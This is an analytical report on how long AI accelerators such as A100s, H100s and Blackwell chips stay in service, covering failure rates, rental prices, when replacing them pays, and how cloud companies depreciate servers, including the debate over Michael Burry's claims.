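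The claim also fits the replacement records poorly. If chips lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, owners would lose about a third of them each year. Delta's operators would have replaced around 366 A100s instead of four. Their moderate utilization could explain part of that gap, but hardly a factor of 90. Meta's H100s were used much more heavily, and at that rate about 800 of them would have failed in 54 days, over three times the actual number of GPU-related stoppages.

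Heavily used GPUs might still do well at first and then wear out quickly in their second or third year. The Llama 3 run was too short to test this. Summit's low rate of memory errors over five and a half years is evidence against it, and so is Titan's record, in which most of the older GPUs had no recorded failure even with a defective part. The architect's estimate of one to three years therefore deserves very little weight as an estimate of physical life, though the architect may have meant economic life, which depends on rental prices and newer chips.

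### Hotter chips and liquid cooling

Newer accelerators use far more power than those with long service records, and they are usually cooled by liquid instead of air. Some of the evidence from older accelerators applies to them better than the rest.

Titan's results depend heavily on air cooling. Oak Ridge found that GPUs farther from the cool air were more likely to fail, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, shows lower survival in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one. Liquid cooling carries heat directly away from each chip, so it should remove most of this difference. It also adds pumps, hoses and the risk of leaks, which Titan's failure data doesn't cover.

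Summit is a closer match because it cooled its V100s directly with water. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) linked double-bit errors on Summit to high power use but found no significant link to higher temperatures. That matters for newer racks because liquid cooling lowers a chip's temperature but not its power draw. A Summit server drew at most 2,300 watts for six GPUs and two processors, or about 380 watts per GPU. A GB300 rack draws about 1,900 watts per GPU, about five times as much.

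Larger memory is another reason to expect more failures. Cui and colleagues found that each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100, mostly because Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and its A100s have 40. Both have the same number of spare rows. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes. If errors per gigabyte and the share that lead to replacement stay the same, memory faults would raise the yearly replacement rate from the H100's 0.8% to about 2.5%. This estimate is based on only two H100 replacements, so it is a scenario rather than a forecast.

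Other parts have become more reliable. Delta's A100s had 3,857 errors in a processor that manages the GPU, while its H100s had three, though over a shorter period. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that H100s in cloud servers run twice as long between failures as A100s.

The hardest risk to rule out is a hidden defect like Titan's resistor, which did not cause trouble until about four years after the machine started. Blackwell chips reached buyers in volume in late 2024, so a similar flaw in them might not appear until 2028.

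A reasonable assumption for the permanent failure rate is 1% of accelerators per year, with a range of 0.3% to 4%. The low end is close to the rate for Delta's A100s, and the high end is Titan's rate. After six years, 94% of chips would still work at a 1% failure rate, and 78% would at 4%. If owners keep chips as long as they are useful, a sensible starting point for planned retirement is six years, with a range of five to eight.

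Even a 4% failure rate would remove only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents during 2027, or about 2% of that year's likely purchases.

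## Working out when replacement pays

Most accelerators still work when their owners retire them, so retirement dates depend mainly on money. The purchase price is already spent, so it shouldn't affect the decision, and neither should past income. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years. Its owner should make the same decision about replacing it as if it had earned nothing.

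What matters is future income, and the right comparison depends on whether the owner has spare power and space.

### When power and space are available

In a half-empty data center, an old chip isn't keeping a new one out. The owner should run it as long as its rent covers its cash operating cost. If customers rent the chip for a share u of all hours at r dollars an hour, and keeping it available costs c dollars an hour, then

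yearly net income = 8,760 × (u × r − c)

The chip is worth running while r is above c ÷ u.

Zeoli puts c at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, of which $0.05 is electricity and the rest is colocation (rented space in someone else's data center). Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting about 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026. The lowest worthwhile rent is therefore $0.40 ÷ 0.90 = $0.44 an hour. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists an actual rent of $1.38 an hour, so an A100 earns about $7,400 a year after running costs. Its rent could fall by two-thirds before the owner should switch it off.

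Zeoli uses the same $0.40 an hour for an H100, but that is probably too low. Colocation companies usually charge by the kilowatt, and an H100 draws 75% more power than an A100. Scaling the cost by power gives $0.70 an hour and a lowest worthwhile rent of $0.78. The market rent was $2.75 in September.

Zeoli calculates that A100 rents have fallen 18% a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach $0.44 in about 2032. The true decline has probably been slower, because the calculation compares Amazon's list price of $4.10 at launch with rents at cheaper providers today.

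If the owner has an empty building of its own, switching a chip off saves little more than the cost of electricity, which lowers the threshold to about $0.06. If an A100 would sell for $1,900 now and nothing in a year, keeping it costs another $0.22 an hour in lost resale value, which raises the threshold to $0.69. The A100 passes the test in both cases.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Short-term rent per hour | One-year contract |
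|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | – |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | – |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | – |
| October 2025 | – | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | $2.82 | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | – |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | – |
| November 2026 | $2.95 | – |

The figures through early 2025 and for September come from Zeoli, and the March short-term rent comes from SemiAnalysis. The last two rows come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

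Prices in different columns aren't directly comparable. Part of the nearly 80% fall from $8 in 2023 to $1.70 in 2025 is the discount for signing up for a year. Advertised prices are a third kind of figure. In mid-October the median advertised H100 rent was $3.53, almost 30% above what customers were paying.

The recovery is clearest in the contract column. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, when many observers expected Blackwell to push them down. Demand from AI agents and from image and video generation grew quickly. Memory prices also rose so much that server makers raised their own prices, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped new clusters. AI labs then renewed their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers renewed at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis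 surveys over 100 buyers and sellers, but it also sells rental data and helps arrange rentals.

Ornn's study provides the strongest evidence that even older chips hold their value. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, while the number listed rose 13%. Customers therefore rented about 37% more A100 capacity (1.13 × 0.90 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.37), at prices 20% higher. A rise in both price and quantity points to stronger demand. But the data cover only on-demand rentals that Ornn tracks, and A100s on long contracts may behave differently.

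The study also compares the rent for a five-year term with the rent for one month.

| Chip | Five-year rent as a share of one-month rent |
|---|---|
| A100 | 80% |
| H100 | 60% |
| B200 | 54% |
| H200 | 44% |

The A100's high ratio is too weak a basis for Ornn's conclusion that the chip will keep earning until it is more than eleven years old. Ornn's analysts estimated the long-term rents, and nobody has to trade at them. Ornn also sells price indexes and forward curves for GPU rentals, so it gains if lenders and investors take such curves seriously. The ratio is low for newer chips partly because a shortage has pushed up their one-month rents, which makes the A100 look steadier by comparison.

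A signed contract is better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said in August that prices for older chips were "at or above" where they were years ago. He had earlier said that a batch of H100s went to a new customer at 95% of the original price. The contract commits some A100s to run until nine years after the model's launch, but any installed in 2022 would be only seven years old by then. It also covers only one company's chips, and CoreWeave has good reason to publicize its successes.

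The newest evidence on Blackwell rents is mixed. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) says Ornn's B200 rent rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11 as Anthropic returned chips. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say some AI startups are quietly trying to offload rented servers.

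### How far rents could fall

*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that rents on older chips have a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the owner's cost of keeping the chip running, and the ceiling is what the customer would pay to get the same work done on its own hardware.

We can estimate the ceiling from the price of new hardware. If a 72-GPU rack costs $6.25 million, a GB300 with its share of the rack costs about $87,000. Over six years at a 10% return, the yearly capital cost is 23% of the price, or $2.28 an hour. Running costs add about $1.15 an hour, for a total of $3.43. The same calculation gives $4.08 an hour for a Rubin at $108,000. The table gives a range because a GB300 does the 8-bit arithmetic of about eight A100s but has the memory bandwidth of only four.

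| Old chip | Rent in autumn 2026 | Floor | Ceiling set by GB300 | Ceiling set by Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.38 | $0.44 | $0.43–0.86 | $0.15–0.43 |
| H100 | $2.75 | $0.78 | $1.37–1.44 | $0.46–0.71 |

Both chips rent for well above the ceiling. Customers are paying more for old hardware than the same work would cost on new hardware, presumably because they can't get enough of it. *The Architecture of the Future*, from the investor blog Temple 8, gives about 12,300 tokens a second for a B200 and 3,000 for an H100. At those speeds and November's rents, H100 customers were paying about 27% more per token than B200 customers.

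High rents for A100s and H100s are therefore mainly evidence of a shortage. If suppliers caught up with demand for Rubin, rents for the older chips could fall to their floors within a year or two, and owners would start switching those chips off even where they had space. A forecaster who expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 should expect few retirements during that time and possibly many soon afterward.

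### Why used chips are so cheap

Used chips sell for much less than you would expect from these rents. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that by March 2026 a V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory sold for about $60, down from $10,000 at launch. An A100 with 40 gigabytes sold for $1,900, down from $12,000. At $7,400 a year, that A100 would earn back its price in about three months.

An A100 earns $1.38 an hour only in a working server with power, cooling, a fast network and paying customers, while the $1,900 is the price of a loose card on eBay. Cape Fear Advisors point out that owners rarely dismantle an installed rack, because the powered space is the scarce part. The loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies also restrict sales of GPU servers, so few complete clusters reach the market. Someone with free powered space can usually earn more by filling it with new chips, which limits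 what they will pay for used ones.

Differences between the products matter too. Cao and colleagues use $5,800 for an A100 in another comparison, probably for the 80-gigabyte version that most cloud companies rent out. At that price the chip pays for itself in about nine months, which is less puzzling. The March prices also predate most of the 20% rise in A100 rents.

The V100 price is easier to explain. The cheapest V100 in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was listed at $0.053 an hour. A V100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 0.6 kilowatts, which costs $0.048 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that earns almost nothing after electricity is worth little more than scrap. However, the cheapest listings can be far below typical rents, since GPUTable also lists an H100 at $0.158 an hour.

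Cao and colleagues fitted resale prices with a curve in which chips lose value faster as they age. Extending the curve by a year gives a price of about $280 for the 40-gigabyte A100 in March 2027. The curve is a poor basis for a forecast because it ignores shortages and because a price that low would be hard to reconcile with a rent anywhere near $1.38.

### Where power is scarce

In a full data center, the owner has to compare what old and new chips would earn from the same megawatt. Refreshing pays when

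Nₙ − A − V > Nₒ − D

Nₙ and Nₒ are the yearly net income per megawatt of the new and old chips. A is the yearly capital cost of the new chips, V is the yearly cost of converting the space, and D is the yearly value of selling the old chips now. If used chips lose 30% of their value in a year and the cost of capital is 10%, D is 40% of the resale price.

The table below works this out for replacing A100s or H100s with GB300s. Its resale prices, $5,800 for an A100 and $18,500 for an H100, come from Cao and colleagues and favor replacement. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the GB300's rent in July at $6.75 on one-year terms and about $4.00 at a price fixed for six years. The six-year price is the right one here because the new chip has to earn back its cost over its whole life. The assumed conversion cost is $5.5 million per megawatt,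 made up of $3 million for liquid cooling and power equipment and about $2.5 million of income lost during three months of work.

| Per megawatt, per year | Keep A100s | Keep H100s | Install GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,250 | 714 | 435 |
| Rent per hour | $1.38 | $2.75 | $4.00 |
| Share of hours rented | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Rental income | $13.6m | $15.5m | $15.2m |
| Cash operating cost | −$4.4m | −$4.4m | −$4.4m |
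| Capital cost (A) | – | – | −$8.7m |
| Conversion (V) | – | – | −$1.3m |
| Yearly value of resale (D) | −$2.9m | −$5.3m | – |
| Left over | $6.3m | $5.8m | $0.9m |

(Rounded figures may not add exactly.)

At July's six-year rent, refreshing is much less profitable than keeping the old chips, because the GB300s earn about as much per megawatt and the owner has to pay for them. Cash operating cost doesn't affect the result because it depends on power, which is the same in every column.

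### Where the answer flips

The new chip's average rent over six years would have to reach these levels for a refresh to pay:

| New chip | To replace A100s | To replace H100s |
|---|---|---|
| B200 in air-cooled servers | $4.50 | $4.30 |
| GB300 | $5.40 | $5.30 |
| Rubin | $6.20 | $6.10 |

The B200 row is based on Cao and colleagues' price of $600,000 for an eight-GPU system, a total draw of 2 kilowatts per GPU, one month of lost income, and no new cooling.

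Blackwell rents have risen since July and may now be close to these thresholds. In late November a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and a B300, which uses the same chip as the GB300, for $10.85. Applying Ornn's 54% ratio gives five-year rents of about $5.10 and $5.80. With only five years to recover the cost, the thresholds for replacing A100s are about $4.75 for the B200 and $5.80 for the GB300. By this estimate, replacing A100s with B200s would be slightly profitable, and replacing them with GB300s would break even. But the ratio dates from August and September, and long-term rents usually rise less than short-term ones, so actual five-year rents may be lower.

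Claims of short payback aren't enough to show that replacement pays. CFi.CN reports that a B200 repays its cost in about nine months at current rents. When the cost of the complete system is included, at $75,000 per GPU, payback takes about 15 months if rents hold.

Rubin could change the answer more decisively. The rent needed to justify a refresh is only about 15% higher for a Rubin than for a GB300. If a Rubin rented for 1.57 times as much as a GB300, in line with its higher chip price, it would bring in $6.28 at July's GB300 rent of $4.00, and a refresh would just pay. If it rented for 2.4 times as much, in line with its higher memory bandwidth, it would bring in $9.60 and a refresh would pay easily.

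The rule also shows how scarce power must be before replacement pays. A100s earn $6.3 million a year per megawatt after allowing for resale, on top of the $4.4 million they cost to run. An owner who can get another megawatt for less than the total, $10.7 million a year, should keep the A100s and put the new chips on the extra megawatt. That threshold is about 2.4 times the ordinary cost of power and space. For H100s the multiple is 2.3.

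Memory is likely to limit chip supply in 2027, so most owners will have fewer new chips than they want and will put them in new buildings first. They will probably replace old chips mainly at sites that can't get more power, and keep A100s and H100s running elsewhere. For chips that reach six years of service in 2027, the starting assumption of a six-year life is therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

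### Rack density and cooling

The calculation per megawatt assumes that new chips can use the old chips' power, which isn't always true. An air-cooled rack of A100 servers might draw 25 kilowatts, and a GB300 rack draws about 140. A hall with 100 such A100 racks supplies 2.5 megawatts, enough for 17 GB300 racks. Most of the floor would be empty, and each new rack would need a much larger power feed, pipes for liquid cooling and a floor that can bear its weight.

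Owners who can't make these changes can install air-cooled B200 servers instead. But each of these draws roughly 14 kilowatts for eight GPUs, so a hall that supplies only 10 kilowatts per rack can't run one, though it can run an A100 server, which draws about half as much. The owner of such a hall must either keep the old chips or rebuild, however rents change.

The amount worth spending on conversion depends heavily on rent. If GB300 rent averages $5.50 an hour over six years, the owner of an A100 site could spend up to about $7 million per megawatt on conversion, including lost income. At $6.00 an hour, the limit is about $15 million.

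### The value of waiting

A refresh that pays today may still be a mistake, because it fills the space with chips that the owner will want to keep for years. Suppose refreshing now would raise yearly income by g for six years. Waiting a year gives up the first year's gain but allows the owner to install a better chip that adds g′ in each of the other five. At a 10% return, the six payments are worth 4.36g today and the five later ones 3.45g′, so waiting is better when

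g′ > 1.26 × g

If GB300s rent for an average of $6.00, replacing A100s with them adds about $2.2 million a year per megawatt. Waiting a year for Rubin would be better if Rubin rented for more than about $7.00, which is 17% more than the GB300. Rubin's higher bandwidth should easily justify that premium.

Waiting for the next generation is most attractive when a refresh is barely profitable, because g is then small and almost any improvement exceeds it. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that owners refresh as soon as rents cross the thresholds above. If the next generation would add another $1 million a year per megawatt, the GB300 threshold for replacing A100s rises from $5.40 to about $6.40.

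Rising hardware prices weaken the case for waiting. Temple 8 argues that a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later because of memory prices. Delivery queues also weaken it, because an owner who gives up a place in line may wait much longer than a year.

### Research on refresh timing

Studies of refresh timing support irregular intervals more than any particular number of years. In *An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency*, Nikolaou, Gabbay and colleagues (2025) tested every possible upgrade plan for a data center running from 2010 to 2022, using data on 11 server models. They scored each plan by dividing the queries it handled by the product of its cost and its carbon emissions. The best plan kept its four servers for one, two, four and five years, and scored 19% better than the best plan with a fixed cycle.

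The intervals grew longer as progress slowed. In the study's data, queries per watt rose by a factor of 2.4 at the first upgrade, 1.7 at the second and 1.2 at the third. By the same logic, it probably makes sense to refresh when a generation brings a large jump, as Rubin does, and to skip small steps such as the one from the GB200 to the GB300.

The 19% gain is an upper limit on what an owner could achieve. The winning plan was based on information about every future server, while the fixed plans were based only on information about those already on sale, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of flexible timing from that of foresight. The servers also used ordinary processors, not GPUs, and the score doesn't measure profit.

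*CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test for a fixed amount of work. An upgrade pays if buying and running the new hardware costs less than running the old hardware. One Rubin does the 8-bit arithmetic of 28 A100s. Those A100s cost about $98,000 a year to run, while the Rubin costs $36,000 a year including capital, so replacing them pays. For work limited by memory bandwidth, one Rubin replaces only about ten A100s, which cost $34,000 a year to run, so keeping them is slightly cheaper.

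This test suits an owner whose workload isn't growing. It leaves out the extra income from using the freed power to run more chips, so it understates the benefit of replacing hardware when customers are waiting for capacity.

*CEO-DC* also cites advice from Li and colleagues to replace GPUs every two years and ordinary processors every four, based on how quickly GPUs become more energy-efficient at inference. But electricity is a small part of a GPU's cost. An owner who scrapped a GB300 after two years would have to recover $5.70 an hour in capital cost alone, or about $6.90 with running costs. Even July's one-year rental rate of $6.75 an hour wouldn't cover the total, so replacing GPUs every two years pays only if the owner can resell them for a good price.

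The environmental case for early replacement is stronger. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimate that replacing hardware more than four years old could cut its projected emissions by at least 75% in many countries with fairly carbon-intensive electricity. They also find that current carbon incentives are too weak to change what data centers buy. The four-year figure is therefore a poor guide to when owners will retire chips.

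### Passing older chips to less demanding work

Owners can also move old chips to easier jobs, as Jean Zay's operators do after five or six years. New chips are usually used for the largest models, which need a lot of memory and fast connections. Older chips can run smaller models or do work where nobody is waiting for an answer, such as overnight testing.

How well this works depends on the model. Ornn estimates the cost of renting enough computing power to produce a million output tokens at full use:

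| Chip | Llama-2-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

The second model, gpt-oss-120b, uses only 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic. The A100 is the cheapest chip for this model but the most expensive for Llama-2-70B. The comparison is rough because the A100 and H100 results for gpt-oss-120b come from different software setups, and Ornn estimated the A100's result for Llama-2-70B.

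Cao and colleagues tested a more extreme case by running 128 used V100s for a year. At March 2026 prices, the cluster would cost $22,000, including servers. For a model with 8 billion parameters, their figures imply that one B200 does the work of about 36 V100s. The B200 costs roughly $15,800 more per year in capital than those V100s, but they use about 172,000 kilowatt-hours more electricity per year at full power. The V100s are therefore cheaper only where electricity costs less than about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one B200 replaces about 375 V100s, and the V100s would cost more even if electricity were one cent per kilowatt-hour.

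Reuse also takes preparation. Cao and colleagues had to write their own software to spread a model across so many weak chips, and they recommend 10% spare GPUs to cover failures. In *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports a warning from the equipment recycler Re-Teck that valuable hardware can sit idle if owners don't plan its second use before installing it. Re-Teck makes money from such plans, but the V100 cluster supports its warning.

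Forecasters should keep a chip in the installed base when its owner moves it to easier work. When a company sells a chip to another, the chip leaves the seller's total but not the world's, so a worldwide forecast should count it as retired only when its last owner switches it off.

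## Reading depreciation schedules

The accounting lives in companies' annual reports are useful to forecasters because changes in them reflect managers' expectations and because much of today's spending has yet to reduce profit. They do not show when companies will retire the hardware.

### Straight-line depreciation

Take an eight-GPU server that costs $600,000. Under straight-line depreciation, the method hyperscalers generally use, the owner deducts the same amount from profit every year:

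yearly charge = (cost − expected resale value) ÷ accounting life

A $600,000 server with a six-year life and no resale value has a depreciation charge of $100,000 a year. After four years, its book value, meaning the cost not yet charged, is $200,000. If the owner scraps it then, the remaining $200,000 is deducted from profit at once. If the server is still running in year seven, its book value is zero even though it works as before.

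An asset's useful life is management's estimate. Alphabet lists useful lives among the estimates behind its accounts, alongside credit losses and income taxes. When a company revises a useful life, only future depreciation charges change. If the server's owner starts with a five-year life, at $120,000 a year, and extends it to six after two years, the remaining $360,000 is spread over four years, at $90,000 a year. That is less than the $100,000 a year it would have charged with a six-year life from the start, so an extension raises profit by more than the new life alone would suggest.

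Sean (2026) points out in *GPU Depreciation Explained* that none of the filings has a separate line for GPUs, so one accounting life may cover AI chips, ordinary servers and network equipment. Cooper (2026) adds in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that US rules, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately. Depreciating a $600,000 server evenly over six years results in a charge of $100,000 a year. If GPUs made up 72% of the server's price and lasted four years, and the rest lasted eight, separate schedules would raise the first-year charge to $129,000.

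### How accounting lives have changed since 2020

| Effective date | Company | Server life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Amazon | 3 → 4 |
| July 2020 | Microsoft | 3 → 4 |
| January 2021 | Alphabet | 3 → 4 |
| January 2022 | Amazon | 4 → 5 |
| July 2022 | Microsoft | 4 → 6 |
| January 2023 | Alphabet | 4 → 6 |
| January 2023 | CoreWeave | 5 → 6 |
| By 2024 | Meta | 4 → 5 |
| January 2024 | Amazon | 5 → 6 |
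| June 2024 | Oracle | 5 → 6 |
| January 2025 | Amazon | 6 → 5 for some equipment |
| January 2025 | Meta | 5 → 5.5 for most equipment |

Each extension raised reported profit. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* reports that the extensions cut Amazon's depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024. Amazon justified the 2022 change by citing better hardware, software and data center designs.

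In January 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life of some servers and network equipment, while Meta extended the useful life of its servers. Amazon cited the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, and its change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. Meta's extension reduced depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta's depreciation grew 16% that year and would have grown about 34% without the extension.

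Amazon and Meta ended up with similar useful lives, though, at five to six years for Amazon and five and a half for Meta. Cooper argues that different useful lives for similar equipment don't show that either company is wrong, because each estimates how long it will use the equipment in its own business.

Amazon doesn't say how much equipment it moved to five years, but the amount can be roughly estimated from the extra depreciation. Cutting the life of new equipment from six years to five raises the quarterly charge by 1/120 of the equipment's cost. The extra charge was $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 and about $500 million in the fourth, which implies roughly $26 billion and $60 billion of equipment. The amount more than doubled within a year, which suggests that it includes the AI servers Amazon was buying fastest.

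The annual reports that Sean reviewed in October 2026 show no further changes to server lives. The main change in 2026 was that Microsoft extended the life of its data center buildings from 15 years to 25. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the effect of capex on profit. The longer life cuts the yearly depreciation charge on a new building by 40%, but it does not affect how long Microsoft will run its chips.

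### Michael Burry's claim and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, claimed in November 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports that Burry expected this to inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Burry assumed that AI hardware lasts two to three years. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* gives a higher estimate, with profits inflated by 24% on average and by up to 62% at Oracle.

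Burry argues that the long lives of earlier chips are no longer a guide to how long newer ones will last. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year instead of every 18 to 24 months, and each is so much more efficient that the old ones may no longer be worth running.

On his assumptions, $176 billion now looks too low. The four largest spenders are on course to buy about $475 billion of servers and network equipment in 2026. Depreciating that one year's purchases over three years instead of six would add $79 billion a year to expenses, or about $198 billion by the end of 2028. But a shorter life makes the charges fall earlier without changing their total. From mid-2029, the equipment would be fully depreciated on the three-year schedule, while the six-year schedule would still charge $79 billion a year.

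Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia said that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years based on how long they last in practice, and that A100s still run at high utilization. Nvidia has an interest in long depreciation periods because they make its chips look cheaper to own. A Bernstein analyst quoted by Oninvest also found most large cloud companies' schedules reasonable. Burry stood by his analysis.

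Accountants mostly rejected the charge of fraud. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that US rules treat a change in useful life as a revised estimate, not the correction of an error, and that auditors must be able to check the evidence for it. Cooper notes that managers also have a reason to be realistic, since an estimate that proves too long leads to higher charges or a loss later.

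Cooper's point about resale value weakens the claim further. National Law Review cites reports of H100 systems selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Cutting the $600,000 server's life from six years to three doubles the annual charge only if the server is worthless after three years. If it could be sold then for 40% of its cost, the charge would be $120,000 a year, only 20% more than on the six-year schedule.

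### Early retirement, falling income and reported profit

Burry's claim combines three issues: whether chips are retired early, whether the income they earn falls early, and whether reported profit looks too high. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns against using evidence about one issue to settle another. For example, the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right.

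The evidence on early retirement is mostly against Burry. Public laboratories have run accelerators for about six years, and A100s, released in 2020, still rent for well above their running costs.

A GPU's income falls early in its life. Zeoli's $40,000 H100 from late 2023 brought in $32,500 after running costs in its first year but only $14,700 in its third. Those first-year rents came during an exceptional shortage, so income may fall more slowly for later buyers.

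Chris Brightman, chief executive of the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues from falling income that AI hardware has an economic life of about three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that he puts an H100's profit at $36,000 in year two and its loss at $4,400 in year four. His test deducts depreciation and the cost of capital, which an owner can't recover by switching the chip off. His returns for those years, 137% and −34%, imply depreciation of about $6,700 a year. If the loss includes that charge, the chip still earned at least $2,200 in cash in year four, and its owner should have kept it running.

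Brightman also argues that only about a third of hyperscalers' AI capex goes to expansion. That is hard to reconcile with how fast purchases have grown. At growth of 2.5 times a year, only 6% of all the computing power ever bought is more than three years old, so replacing it would take a small part of current spending.

### How growth flatters margins

Reported profit can look too high even if six years is the right life. The table compares the straight-line charge for Zeoli's H100 with a front-loaded one called sum-of-years'-digits, assuming the H100 earns $12,000 a year after running costs in years four to six. The front-loaded method multiplies the cost by the number of years left, counting the current one, and divides by 21 (1 + 2 + … + 6).

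| Year | Net income | Straight-line charge | Share of income | Front-loaded charge | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | 21% | $11,429 | 35% |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | 37% | $9,524 | 54% |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | 45% | $7,619 | 52% |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | 56% | $5,714 | 48% |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | 56% | $3,810 | 32% |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | 56% | $1,905 | 16% |
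| Total | $101,000 | $40,000 | 40% | $40,000 | 40% |

Under straight-line depreciation, a young chip looks much more profitable than an old one. A fast-growing fleet consists mostly of young chips, so the whole company looks more profitable too.

| Yearly growth in purchases | Straight-line charge as a share of fleet income | Front-loaded charge as a share of fleet income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
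| 50% | 31% | 41% |
| 75% | 29% | 41% |

At 75% growth, the company reports 71% of its chips' net income as profit. If purchases level off, that share gradually falls to 60% over about six years, even if no chip fails and the accounting life is correct. The four largest spenders' capex was up 84% in the third quarter of 2026, so their margins are now getting most of this benefit from growth.

The effect remains without the unusual H100 rents of 2023. If net income instead falls 20% a year and totals the same amount, the straight-line share is 30% at 75% growth and 32% at 50% growth. The effect disappears only if income stays constant as the chip ages.

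### Front-loaded schedules and loan repayments

US rules allow front-loaded depreciation, but Zeoli finds no company in the industry using it. MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground*, whose author bets against Burry's view, accepts that this method may fit GPUs better. But front-loading would cut reported profit just as investors are watching AI returns most closely, so finance chiefs have little reason to adopt it.

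But front-loading would record too little depreciation on Zeoli's H100 in its last two years. Rental-car companies instead base depreciation on used-car prices and revise it every quarter. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when the resale value of its electric cars fell. GPU owners using this method would have raised their depreciation charges as rents fell through 2025 and lowered them when rents recovered in 2026.

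Lenders want their money back faster than the chips depreciate on straight-line schedules. Zeoli reports that loans secured by GPUs usually run for three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract. The table compares the H100's book value with a four-year loan for the full $40,000, repaid in equal installments.

| End of year | Book value, straight-line | Book value, front-loaded | Loan outstanding |
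|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33,333 | $28,571 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $26,667 | $19,048 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $20,000 | $11,429 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $13,333 | $5,714 | $0 |

CoreWeave's loan agreements depreciate GPUs over six years with no resale value, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and limit borrowing by contracted revenue. The lenders rely on the customer's payments, which end with the contract, so short loans don't show that lenders expect chips to have short useful lives. Signed contracts also limit how many chips the smaller cloud companies can buy with debt.

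### Write-downs

Rajgopal explains that under US rules, a company has to write equipment down, which means cutting its book value ahead of schedule, only if the total cash it expects from using and selling the equipment is less than that book value. The test doesn't discount later cash, and it usually covers groups of assets instead of single chips.

After three years, the H100 has a book value of $20,000. If tested on its own, with no resale value, it would fail the test only if it earned less than about $6,700 a year after running costs. On Zeoli's assumptions, that means an average rent below $1.49 an hour, compared with $2.75 in September 2026. Rents could fall by over 40% before causing a write-down, so write-downs are a late sign of falling rents.

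A write-down lowers the book value of assets but doesn't in itself take any chips out of use either. Baidu's $2.2 billion write-down in 2025, which Burry attacked (Benzinga, 2025), is an example. Charges for early retirement are more informative because they cover equipment that a company has decided to retire, which belongs in Rₜ. According to Cooper, Amazon took about $920 million of these charges when it also shortened its accounting lives.

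### What a forecaster can use

A cut in accounting life is stronger evidence about managers' expectations than an extension, because it lowers profit. Amazon's cut is a reason to test a five-year service life for part of its fleet. Meta's extension is weaker evidence for longer service, because it immediately raised Meta's profit. Both companies made their changes on January 1, so a forecaster should check the annual reports published early each year.

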